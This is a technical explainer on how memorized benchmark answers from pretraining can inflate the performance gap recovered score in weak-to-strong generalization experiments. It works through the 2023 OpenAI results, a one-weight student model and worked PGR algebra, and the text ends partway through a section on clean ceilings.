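# How Memorized Answers Inflate Performance Gap Recovered in Weak-to-Strong Experiments

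## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored and where memorized answers enter

Weak-to-strong generalization is when a large pretrained model becomes more accurate than the smaller model whose error-prone labels it was finetuned on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and introduced a score for it, performance gap recovered (PGR), which depends on correct answers to a test. If the large model was trained on the test questions and answers during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, it can reproduce those answers. PGR can then rise even if the large model learned nothing from the smaller one.

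Weak-to-strong experiments stand in for a problem that researchers cannot yet study directly. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs, then training the model further to reinforce the highly rated ones. This depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code that no human could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. Humans would then be weak supervisors of a stronger system, and nobody would have the true labels needed to check the outcome.

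Weak-to-strong experiments stand in for this arrangement by replacing the human with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one, on a task for which humans do have the answers. Burns and colleagues had reason to expect success because a strong pretrained model may already have the relevant ability, so the supervisor only has to bring it out. Pretraining is also the source of the problem with memorized answers, because it can leave the model with a stored answer to a test item as well as a general ability.

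### The procedure

One of the 22 language datasets in the 2023 experiments was SciQ, a set of 13,679 multiple-choice science questions assembled with the help of crowd workers. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) describes the dataset. One SciQ question asks which word always describes changes "from a less-ordered state to a more-ordered state", such as a liquid turning solid. The options are exothermic, unbalanced, reactive and endothermic. The right answer is exothermic, because a freezing liquid gives off heat.

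Burns and colleagues turned such questions into yes/no items. Each item pairs the question with one candidate answer, and its true label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The freezing question might become one item with "exothermic" (label 1) and another with "endothermic" (label 0).

1. Researchers finetune a small pretrained model on true labels, using one half of the training data. This model is the weak supervisor.
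2. The weak supervisor labels the other half, which it has not trained on. Its predictions are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong. In the language tasks they are probabilities, so the supervisor might give "endothermic" a 0.7 chance of being correct.
3. Researchers finetune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and its finetuning includes no true labels.
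4. They finetune another copy of the larger model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling.
5. They test all three models on a separate test set with true labels.

Burns and colleagues kept all items made from the same question in the same half of the data, so that the supervisor could not train on "exothermic" and then label "endothermic". EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, used four separate portions of each dataset: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop the student's training, and one for the final test. These precautions keep test items out of finetuning, but they can't keep them out of pretraining, which finished before the data was divided.

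### Performance gap recovered

PGR expresses the student's improvement over its supervisor as a fraction of the improvement that true labels would have brought:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the test has 1,000 items. The weak supervisor gets 600 right, the strong student 720 and the strong ceiling 800. The student got 120 more right than the supervisor, and the ceiling got 200 more, so PGR is 120/200, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would score 0. One that did as well as the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0.

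The PGR formula requires a gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. EleutherAI set aside four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on its accuracy measure, because there was almost nothing left to recover. PGR therefore depends on the strong ceiling as much as on the student. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", which includes memorized answers as well as skills. If the ceiling model has memorized test answers, the denominator changes too, so contamination's effect on PGR is harder to see than its effect on plain accuracy.

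In the example, the three totals would be the same whether the student worked out its 120 extra answers or recalled them. This is true of any test score, but it matters more here because researchers read PGR as evidence about supervision. A PGR of 0.6 is supposed to mean that flawed labels drew out 60% of what true labels would have.

Researchers still use PGR. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used it to compare human researchers with AI agents at improving weak-to-strong training. Two of its authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. When researchers or agents select methods by PGR, any part of the score that comes from memorized answers also affects which methods they select.

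### Where a memorized answer can act

Recall means producing a stored answer to a recognized item without working it out. It can affect the experiment during both the student's finetuning and the test.

In the finetuning case, the item pairs the freezing question with "endothermic", and the weak supervisor has wrongly given it a probability of 0.7. Training moves the student's prediction towards 0.7, but if the student has memorized "exothermic" as the answer, it may keep that answer despite the label. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, though a student can avoid copying a wrong label through understanding as well as recall.

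The student gets no weak label at test time. It rejects "endothermic" because it has memorized the correct answer to that question. If the weak supervisor got the question wrong, the recalled answer adds one to the student's lead over the supervisor, just as a reasoned answer would.

Only recall of test answers affects PGR directly, because researchers compute the score on the test set alone. Recall of training answers can affect it indirectly, by teaching the student to rely on memorized answers. Suppose the weak labels are right 70% of the time and the student can recall the true answer to most of the training items. Its recalled answers then match the labels on roughly 70% of those items. To fit the labels better, the student would have to learn where the supervisor goes wrong, and those errors may be hard to predict. If they are, finetuning can reward the student for giving memorized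 answers, and the student can continue to do so on the test.

The habit's effect on test accuracy depends on the test items. An exposed item appeared with its answer in the student's pretraining data, so the habit produces a correct answer that the weak labels did not supply. A clean item did not appear there, so the student has no answer to recall and must rely on whatever else it has learned. Resisting wrong labels on exposed training items may also make the student better on clean test items, for example by keeping it from learning the supervisor's mistakes. That would be a real improvement in accuracy on new questions, but it would still depend partly on stored answers, which a superhuman system may lack on tasks that no human has solved. This account follows from how the experiment works, but Burns and colleagues did not test it.

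Some training methods give the student's own answers a larger role. EleutherAI tried using a trained student to relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. In a procedure like that, an answer recalled on a training item becomes a label for the next model. (EleutherAI found no consistent gain from doing this.)

The weak supervisor may have been trained on the same answers as the student. In the 2023 experiments it very probably was, since all the models shared GPT-4's pretraining dataset. Exposure alone would then give the student no advantage, but a larger model may get more out of the same exposure. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes pretraining dozens of language models on text containing varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Larger models benefited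 more from the contamination at any number of copies. The same effect would widen a student's lead over its supervisor, but its size may differ in the 2023 language tasks, where students gave yes/no judgments instead of writing out solutions.

### Three ways to have met a question before

"The model has seen this before" can mean several things, and not all of them give the same reason to doubt PGR. The freezing question illustrates the differences.

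Verbatim item exposure is exposure to the exact text of a question together with its answer. The student would have read the SciQ question, perhaps in a copy of the dataset posted online, with "exothermic" marked as correct. The experiment presents the question in yes/no form, so the student still has to connect the stored answer with a slightly different format, but it needs no chemistry to do so. This is a practical concern for weak-to-strong work because the students usually start out as base models, which have only been pretrained, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of such models.

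Reworded exposure means that a model has seen a paraphrase or near-duplicate of the question together with its answer. For example, a quiz page might ask whether a liquid gives off or takes in heat when it becomes a solid, and print the answer underneath. A model can also learn SciQ answers more directly, from the textbooks used to write the questions. Welbl and colleagues had crowd workers write SciQ's questions from paragraphs in 28 openly licensed science textbooks, and the paragraph behind the freezing question states that changes like freezing are always exothermic. A developer could delete every copy of SciQ from a pretraining dataset and still leave that sentence in place.

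Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, uses the term "semantic duplicates" for training items that have the same content as a test item but different wording. Standard filters miss them because they compare strings of text, so a search for exact matches can find nothing even when the model was trained on a test's answers many times. Spiesberger found semantic duplicates of every item in MBPP, a programming benchmark, in the training corpus of the open model Olmo.

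Domain knowledge is knowledge of a subject that lets a model answer questions it has never seen. Here the student can work out that freezing is exothermic because its training data included two facts: melting ice absorbs heat, and a substance must release the same heat when the change is reversed. The data included neither the question nor a restatement of it. If training on weak labels leads the student to use such knowledge, that is the intended result of the experiment, and it would be a mistake to discount the answer because the training data included relevant chemistry.

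The textbook sentence can act as a reworded answer key for a model that memorized only its wording, or help teach chemistry to a model that learned it along with the rest of the chapter. One correct answer to the freezing question cannot distinguish these cases. Tests that can distinguish them have to vary the question or control what the model read.

### What the 2023 paper said about leakage

Burns and colleagues themselves listed this problem, which they called "pretraining leakage," as one of two main remaining differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. (The other was that future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors' errors.) They argued that pretraining data implicitly contains human supervision. The strong models had been trained on text that displays human-level performance, which may make that performance artificially easy to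 elicit. Superhuman abilities might never appear in text. A model would then have to acquire them less directly, and they might be harder to elicit with weak labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses SciQ as its example of leakage, calling it "highly likely" that simple science questions similar to those in SciQ were present, at least implicitly, in its models' pretraining data. The paper acknowledges that leakage could make its results "overly optimistic". It also conjectures that leakage helps prompting, where a model gets instructions or a few worked examples and no further training, more than it helps finetuning, but leaves that conjecture for later work.

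The warning from Burns and colleagues covers more than memorized test items. A pretraining dataset can contain many human-level answers to science questions without containing any SciQ questions. Questions "similar to" those in SciQ could be reworded test items or just material from which a model learns the subject. The warning gives a reason to expect some inflation, but Burns and colleagues did not measure how much of their PGR came from memorized items. To do that, they would have had to sort the test items into exposed and clean ones and calculate PGR on the clean items alone (clean PGR).

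Later work has not filled this gap. Wen and colleagues state that they made sure their datasets "cannot be simply solved by memorizing pre-training data". That is a sensible safeguard, but a dataset can meet it and still contain some exposed items. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The task was to judge which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. Only students from later checkpoints beat their weak supervisors, so pretraining evidently supplies something students need to benefit from weak labels. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal representations, and they found that students did better when a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from those representations. But more pretraining also exposes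 a model to more text in which answers might appear, and their experiment does not separate the effect of better representations from the effect of this exposure.

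## OpenAI's 2023 experiments: how a student can override wrong labels

Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments on 22 public language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on private data that OpenAI had used in training ChatGPT. Their supervisors and students were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. The largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on the language datasets, but on the private data students usually recovered about a tenth of it.

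Pretraining data is more likely to contain the answers to public datasets than to private ones, so memorized answers would produce this pattern. Several other causes would too, and the 2023 experiments provide some evidence for telling them apart.

### Results on language, chess and preference data

The language datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. Burns and colleagues balanced the yes/no items so that guessing scores 50%. They also replaced each model's next-word prediction layer with a small classifier that chooses between two labels. They trained students for at most two passes through the data and chose when to stop by checking accuracy against weak labels on held-out items. PGR was above 20% even when a very small model supervised a very large one. It rose with the size of the supervisor and the size of the student.

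For confidentiality, the published plots label the datasets by number instead of name, so readers can't check whether SciQ, the researchers' example of likely leakage, had a higher PGR than the other datasets.

In the chess experiments, a model receives the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and must produce the best next move. The weak label is the move to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the language result. Burns and colleagues improved the chess scores by "bootstrapping", in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the student. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and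 not at all on the private data.

The private data consists of conversations, candidate replies, and human raters' choices between pairs of replies. A model that predicts these choices is called a reward model, because developers use its predictions to decide which replies to reinforce. PGR on this task was roughly 10% and almost never went above 20%.

### How often students copied wrong labels

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the fraction of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer, to see whether students were copying their supervisors. Suppose a supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes/no items right, and the student agrees with it on 540 of those and on 240 of the 400 it got wrong. Agreement is then 780 out of 1,000. They can agree on at most 600 correct answers, so if they agree on more than 600 items, the student has repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

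The student in this example gets 700 items right. It agreed with a correct answer on 540 of them and rejected a wrong one on the other 160. The items are yes/no questions, so rejecting a wrong answer always means giving the right one.

In all three settings, students trained only on the weak labels often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students agreed less, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels it trains on. They suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when finetuning data is limited. Memorized answers could contribute to the same trend if larger models retain more of the answers they have read, but the experiments did not test this.

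Students also copied more as training went on. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, test accuracy often rose at first and then fell, sometimes before the student had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the true labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. (The researchers call this "cheating", since a real weak supervisor would have no true labels to consult.)

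A student can override wrong labels without having memorized the right answers. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a small neural network that starts from random weights and learns from the labels of an even simpler network. They proved that with plentiful data the student can classify new examples almost perfectly while disagreeing with a meaningful share of its training labels. In their simulations, the student lost its advantage over the supervisor when they kept training it until it fitted every label. Because this student had no pretraining, it must have learned the correct pattern from the weak labels. A student that beats its supervisor is therefore not necessarily recalling memorized answers, though a pretrained student can get the same result more easily that way.

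### A model with one weight

A student with one adjustable number is enough to show how recall can override wrong labels. Suppose every training item is exposed and the student's stored answers are all correct. The student has one feature, r, which is +1 if the candidate answer matches the stored answer and −1 if it doesn't. For the freezing question, r is +1 for "exothermic" and −1 for "endothermic".

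The student's probability that the candidate is correct is σ(a·r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training can change only the weight a. At a = 0, the student ignores recall and gives every item a probability of 0.5. A positive weight makes it follow the stored answer, and a negative weight makes it favor the opposite answer.

Let q be the rate at which the weak labels agree with the stored answers, and assume that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to recall. Since σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), the student gives probability σ(a) to the stored verdict on every item, whether that verdict is "yes" or "no". Training minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. The average penalty is:

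L(a) = −q log σ(a) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(a))

The slope of this function is σ(a) − q, so the penalty is lowest where σ(a) = q. Solving for the weight gives a = log(q/(1 − q)). If the labels agree with the stored answers 70% of the time, a = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The student now gives the stored answer a probability of 0.7 on every exposed item. Because that is above 0.5, it chooses the stored answer every time and is 100% accurate on these items, even though only 70% of its labels were correct. The wrong labels lowered its confidence but didn't change any of its answers. The same happens for any label accuracy q above 0.5. It also happens when the labels are probabilities, as in the language experiments, with q as the supervisor's average probability for the stored answer.

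In this model the labels do not teach the student the answer to any question. They only set the weight on recall, which carries over to the test. On a clean item r is 0, and the student can only guess. (How much this raises PGR depends on what the strong ceiling does with the same items.)

A student can also use domain knowledge instead of recall. In that case, the feature is +1 if the student's understanding of chemistry implies that the candidate is correct, and −1 if it implies that the candidate is incorrect. If the labels agree with this feature 70% of the time, the penalty function is the same, the weight is again 0.85, and the student again overrides every wrong label. The student that uses recall and the student that uses chemistry differ only on clean items, so a PGR computed on exposed and clean items together can't show which feature a student used.

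More general theory has the same limitation. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur studied students that minimize squared error, the squared distance between prediction and label. They proved that, under certain conditions, the student's error against the truth is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the weak labels.

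The one-weight example satisfies this bound exactly. The weak labels are completely wrong on 30% of items, so their average squared error is 0.3. The student's prediction is 0.3 away from the truth on every item, so its squared error is 0.09. The student's average squared disagreement with the labels is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. The theorem requires that the student's pretrained representation be able to express the correct answers. It could do this by storing the answers or by capturing the subject.

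Some theories assume that the student already has domain knowledge. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student has already learned a difficult skill by pretraining on a variety of related tasks. The supervisor teaches it a more specialized skill, and the student ends up with both. This plausibly explains how a student could improve legitimately, but because the theory assumes the first skill, it isn't evidence that the 2023 students had such a skill.

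Comparing the two models' outputs also can't establish whether a student's gains come from memorized answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much supervisors' and students' predictions overlapped beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracies. Across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, but a student that has memorized answers its supervisor lacks would also differ from the supervisor and gain.

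Burns and colleagues found evidence that weak labels strengthen something already present in the student. They trained a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from a weighted sum of an unmodified base model's internal activations. It averaged 72% accuracy across a subset of the language tasks. After they finetuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier averaged 78%, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on true labels. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The one-weight model predicts this kind of change, whether the activations carry stored answers or knowledge.

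### When the student can predict the errors

The derivation assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to recall, but real mistakes may be related to it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object to treating weak labels as randomly corrupted copies of the truth. A weak model that gets an item wrong will get the same item wrong again. The algebra above still holds in that case because it doesn't require the mistakes to be random, but it does require that the student have no feature that reveals where they are.

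According to Lang and colleagues, a student corrects a wrong label when fitting it would make the student get similar, correctly labeled items wrong. Recall can connect items that are otherwise dissimilar. For example, questions about freezing and photosynthesis may have nothing in common except that the student has memorized both answers. In the one-weight model, the same weight controls both answers, so fitting a wrong label on one question also lowers the student's confidence in its answer to the other.

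Burns and colleagues tested two extreme kinds of error on SciQ. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers on the internal activations of a medium-sized model. The supervisor received only some of the activations and the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. It did little better than the supervisor. The researchers then flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

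Random label flips satisfy the assumption in the derivation, and the linear classifier is essentially the one-weight model with many more weights. The experiment supports the algebra, using a dataset that probably leaked into the training data. It doesn't show whether the useful activations encoded scientific knowledge or memorized answers.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same resistance to random errors in BERT, an older language model. They finetuned it to mark the names of people, places and organizations in text after scrambling some of the labels. With 30% noise, performance on held-out data fell by only 0.9%. BERT did not fit the wrong labels for a long stretch of training before it began to memorize them. A version of BERT without pretraining did not have this long resistant stage. These errors were also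 random, so the result is weak evidence about how students treat a real supervisor's systematic mistakes.

PGR depends on which items are mislabeled as well as how many. For several language tasks, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as the real supervisor's but had errors on different items. One set had its errors on the longest questions, another on the shortest, a third on the items where the strong ceiling was least confident, and a fourth on items that the ceiling got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between these sets.

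The one-weight model provides a possible explanation. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training items are exposed and 300 of the weak labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 120 of them fall on exposed items and q is 0.7. If all 300 fall on exposed items, the labels match only 100 of the 400 stored answers. Then q is 0.25 and the best weight is log(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.1, so the student learns to give the opposite of its stored answers. Memorized items are probably among those a model is most confident about, so the fourth set of labels may have come close to this case.

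Real supervisors in the 2023 experiments probably showed the opposite pattern of errors. They shared their students' pretraining data, so they may have made fewer mistakes on exposed items than on clean ones. That would raise q above the supervisor's overall accuracy and make recall look like a better guide than it does in the example.

Burns and colleagues also tried making the supervisor's errors as easy to copy as possible. They stated the weak label as an opinion in every prompt (for instance, "I think this is incorrect") and asked the student what it thought. The student could then fit the weak labels perfectly by reading them from the prompt.

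We can represent this by adding a second feature, c, to the one-weight model. It is +1 if the prompt contains the label "correct" and −1 if it contains "incorrect", and the student's probability becomes σ(a·r + b·c). The feature r matches the weak label on 70% of items, while c matches it on all of them. For any value of a, increasing b reduces the penalty, which approaches zero as b grows. The student therefore learns to copy the label in the prompt, and its stored answers stop affecting its output.

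Students in the experiment copied the supervisor. With plain finetuning, average PGR was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original version of the tasks. The models and datasets were unchanged, so the students had been exposed to just as many answers in pretraining. That exposure is therefore not enough to produce a high PGR when copying the supervisor is easier than using the answers.

This limits the contamination argument, but the same limit applies to domain knowledge, which the added sentence also made useless. It doesn't rule out that memorized answers inflated the original language results, because nothing in those prompts made the supervisor's mistakes so easy to predict. The result suggests that memorized answers should inflate PGR most when the supervisor's errors are hard to learn.

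### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues had their greatest success on language tasks with a method that rewards the student for trusting itself. They called it an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The number α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student can therefore learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers count for more. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch become 1, which matches the even split of labels in the datasets.

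In the item that pairs the freezing question with "endothermic", the supervisor wrongly gives that answer a probability of 0.7, and the student gives it 0.2. Ordinary finetuning would pull the student up towards 0.7. With the confidence loss and α at 0.75, the student's answer rounds to 0 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Because this is below 0.2, training slightly lowers the probability the student gives to "endothermic". Even if the supervisor had given "endothermic" a probability of 1, the target would have been only 0.25.

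This calculation doesn't depend on where the 0.2 came from. The confidence loss protects the student's answer equally well whether the student reached it by reasoning that freezing releases heat or memorized "exothermic" from a copy of SciQ. It would also protect a misremembered answer. In the one-weight model, setting α to 0.75 raises the student's probability for each stored answer from 0.7 to 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.925, and the weight from 0.85 to about 2.5.

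The student in that model was already giving all of its stored answers, so the confidence loss doesn't improve its accuracy. The loss helps when a student would otherwise start to copy its supervisor's mistakes, and the experiments fit this. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced agreement between student and supervisor mainly on items the supervisor had got wrong. On a few tasks, students matched the truth more often than they matched their supervisors. Small students, which presumably had less to contribute, did slightly worse with the confidence loss.

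The jump to nearly 80% is the most impressive language result in the study, but it relies more on the student's existing answers than the 25% result does, which makes it more vulnerable to contamination. Contamination didn't necessarily cause the jump, since a student who understood the subjects well would gain from the method in the same way.

The confidence loss also did poorly when the prompt contained the weak label. Average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although some tasks kept a worthwhile gain. The loss offers limited protection because it reinforces whatever answer the student currently gives, which includes copied answers if the student has already learned to copy its supervisor.

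### What the students could do without weak labels

PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not over the student's own score before finetuning. If the student could already do the task, PGR still counts the whole difference between its score and the supervisor's as improvement, even if the weak labels taught it very little.

Burns and colleagues tested students with prompts alone on seven of the language tasks. One prompt contained only instructions, and another also included five examples with true labels. Most models did badly with both. The largest did much better, and on many tasks five examples brought them close to the accuracy they reached by finetuning on true labels. Five examples are too few to teach a model much science, but they can show it which of its existing abilities to use. Labels do the same in the one-weight model, where they only have to establish that the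 weight should be positive.

The researchers then put the supervisor's labels on the five examples in the prompt. This lowered accuracy, but the largest students still matched or beat students finetuned on weak labels in the ordinary way. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both prompting with weak labels and ordinary finetuning. The prompting scores don't separate skill from memorization, because a model that has memorized the test answers may need only a prompt to produce them.

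The chess results show that finetuning on weak labels can make a model worse at a task. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they could attempt a puzzle without finetuning by continuing the game. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

PGR can be positive even when weak finetuning makes the student worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student solves 45% before weak finetuning and 40% after it, and the strong ceiling is 80%. PGR is (40 − 20)/(80 − 20), or about 0.33, although the student's score fell. Reporting the student's score before finetuning alongside PGR would show this drop and how much of the student's lead over the supervisor already existed, though not whether that lead came from memorized answers.

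Chess also involves a weaker form of exposure than SciQ. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, written in the same notation as the puzzles. It may have included games that the puzzles were taken from, though Burns and colleagues do not report any overlap. Even then, the model would have seen the move the player made, which is not always the best one, so remembering it would be less reliable than remembering an answer key.

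### What the low reward-modeling score can show

Reward modeling comes closest to a comparison between private and public data, because human raters' choices in a private dataset are much less likely to have appeared in pretraining than the answers to SciQ. If memorized answers account for much of the PGR on public datasets, PGR should be lower on private ones. PGR was often above 50% for the largest students on the public language tasks, but only roughly 10% on reward modeling.

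The comparison is too confounded to show much. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so even a very good model can't predict every rating. Test accuracies on the task lay between roughly 60% and 72%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling was small. If the gap is ten percentage points, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.1. Predicting a preference is also a different task from judging whether an answer is correct, and a model may not represent "what this rater would like" as clearly as it represents facts.

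The training procedures differed too. Training could stop early on the language tasks, while reward-model students trained on all the data once, and their accuracy often fell during that time. In the headline comparison, the reward-modeling student was at about GPT-3.5's level, whereas the language and chess students were GPT-4. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, so this might account for some of the difference in results. Burns and colleagues listed the contrast between language tasks and reward modeling among the questions they could not answer.

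Later results suggest that preference tasks don't always produce a low PGR. Wen and colleagues' AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, though on different data and after an extensive search for better methods. In the preference experiments by Yao and colleagues, students' accuracy eventually stopped climbing and fluctuated, even as pretraining continued on new text. If more exposure steadily produced more recall, accuracy should have kept rising, but flaws in the weak labels could have held it down, which is how Yao and colleagues explain the plateau.

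In a separate experiment by Burns and colleagues, a vision model also succeeded as a student, even though its pretraining had given it no labels to remember. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require memorized answers, even if they contributed to the language scores.

Another reward-modeling experiment shows that exposure to a task's text can help a student even without the answers. Burns and colleagues trained students to predict the text of the conversations and replies before finetuning them on weak labels. They left out the human ratings and included the replies that raters had liked least, so the text should not have revealed which reply was preferred. This training added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR, even when the strong ceiling model received it too. The researchers cautioned that some replies came from people or stronger models, which could be a mild form of leakage. But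 if training on the material without its ratings can raise PGR, then training on public test questions without their answers might raise it too, and a search of the pretraining data for answer keys would miss that effect.

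## A calculated example: why a contaminated ceiling hides the inflation

The strong ceiling only partly corrects for memorized answers, even though the ceiling model was exposed to the same test answers as the student. Simple algebra shows how much of the advantage from memorization remains.

The accuracies in the examples below are assumptions unless a source is named. The PGRs computed from them are not experimental results.

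### Clean and exposed parts of PGR

Let c be the share of test items that are exposed. Three models and two kinds of item give six accuracies:

| | Accuracy on clean items | Accuracy on exposed items |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | w | w_e |
| Strong student | s | r_s |
| Strong ceiling | g | r_g |

A model's accuracy on the whole test is the average of its two accuracies, weighted by the number of items of each kind. For the student, this is (1 − c)s + c·r_s. Putting the three averages into the PGR formula gives:

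PGR = [(1 − c)(s − w) + c(r_s − w_e)] / [(1 − c)(g − w) + c(r_g − w_e)]

Some of the gap between supervisor and ceiling comes from clean items and some from exposed ones. Let λ (lambda) be the share that comes from exposed items:

λ = c(r_g − w_e) / [(1 − c)(g − w) + c(r_g − w_e)]

Clean PGR is (s − w)/(g − w), and exposed PGR is the same fraction for exposed items, (r_s − w_e)/(r_g − w_e). Measured PGR is a weighted average of the two:

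PGR = (1 − λ) × clean PGR + λ × exposed PGR

The exposed items are weighted by λ, their share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, not by c, their share of the test items. If 20% of the items are exposed but they supply half of the gap, they get half of the weight in the score.

Subtracting clean PGR from both sides gives the size of the distortion:

PGR − clean PGR = λ × (exposed PGR − clean PGR)

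If the ceiling beats the supervisor on both exposed and clean items, contamination inflates PGR when the student recovers a larger fraction of the gap on the exposed items. High student accuracy on exposed items isn't enough to inflate PGR, because the supervisor and the ceiling may also be highly accurate on them.

This derivation works for accuracy and for any other score that averages over items. It doesn't hold exactly for EleutherAI's results, because EleutherAI computed PGR from AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Some of those pairs contain one exposed item and one clean item, so AUC can't be split into an exposed part and a clean part. Recalling memorized answers would presumably still push AUC in the same direction.

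### A student that learned nothing

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items, of which 200 are exposed (c = 0.20). The weak supervisor has memorized nothing and gets 60% of both the clean and the exposed items right (w = w_e = 0.60). The strong ceiling gets 80% of the clean items right (g = 0.80). The student and the ceiling both recall the answer to every exposed item (r_s = r_g = 1).

On the 800 clean items, the student gets 60% right, the same as its supervisor. Weak labels have brought no improvement on new questions, so clean PGR is 0. The totals are:

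| | Clean items right | Exposed items right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Strong student | 480 | 200 | 680 |
| Strong ceiling | 640 | 200 | 840 |

Measured PGR is (680 − 600)/(840 − 600) = 80/240, or 0.33. All 80 items in the numerator are exposed items that the supervisor got wrong and the student got right through memorization.

The same 80 items are also in the denominator, because the ceiling model had memorized them too. On clean items alone, PGR would be 0/160. Contamination adds 80 to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises PGR to 80/240. Adding the same positive number to both parts of a fraction below 1 moves it towards 1, so the shared memorization doesn't cancel. On exposed items the student matches the ceiling exactly, so the formula counts that part of the gap as fully recovered.

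Contamination inflates PGR less for a student that did learn something. If the student is right on 70% of clean items, halfway between supervisor and ceiling, its clean PGR is 0.50. It gets 560 clean items and 200 contaminated items right, 760 in total, so its measured PGR is 160/240, or 0.67. When recall is perfect in both models, the inflation equals λ × (1 − clean PGR). Here λ is 80/240, or one third, so the student with a clean PGR of 0 gains 0.33 and this one gains 0.17.

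This kind of contamination also makes training methods look more alike. The two students are 0.50 apart on clean PGR but only 0.33 on measured PGR.

The inflation can be much larger when true labels teach the larger model little beyond what the supervisor can do. Suppose the ceiling gets only 62% of clean items right (g = 0.62), and everything else stays the same. It then gets 496 + 200 = 696 items right in total, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 96 items. Recall accounts for 80 of them. A student that learned nothing still gets 680 right, so measured PGR is 80/96, or 0.83, although clean PGR is 0.

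These totals would look ordinary in a published table. The supervisor scores 60.0%, the student 68.0% and the ceiling 69.6%, so the student appears to have recovered most of a modest gap. The number of exposed items is the same as before, and only the ceiling's skill on the other items has changed. So even an experimenter who knew c exactly could not tell from c alone how much PGR was inflated.

### How a clean ceiling would expose the problem

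To see what the shared memory hides, we can imagine a ceiling that is as skilled as the original but was never trained on the test answers, so it gets 80% right on both exposed and clean items. Making it would require pretraining the larger model again, which is usually too expensive.

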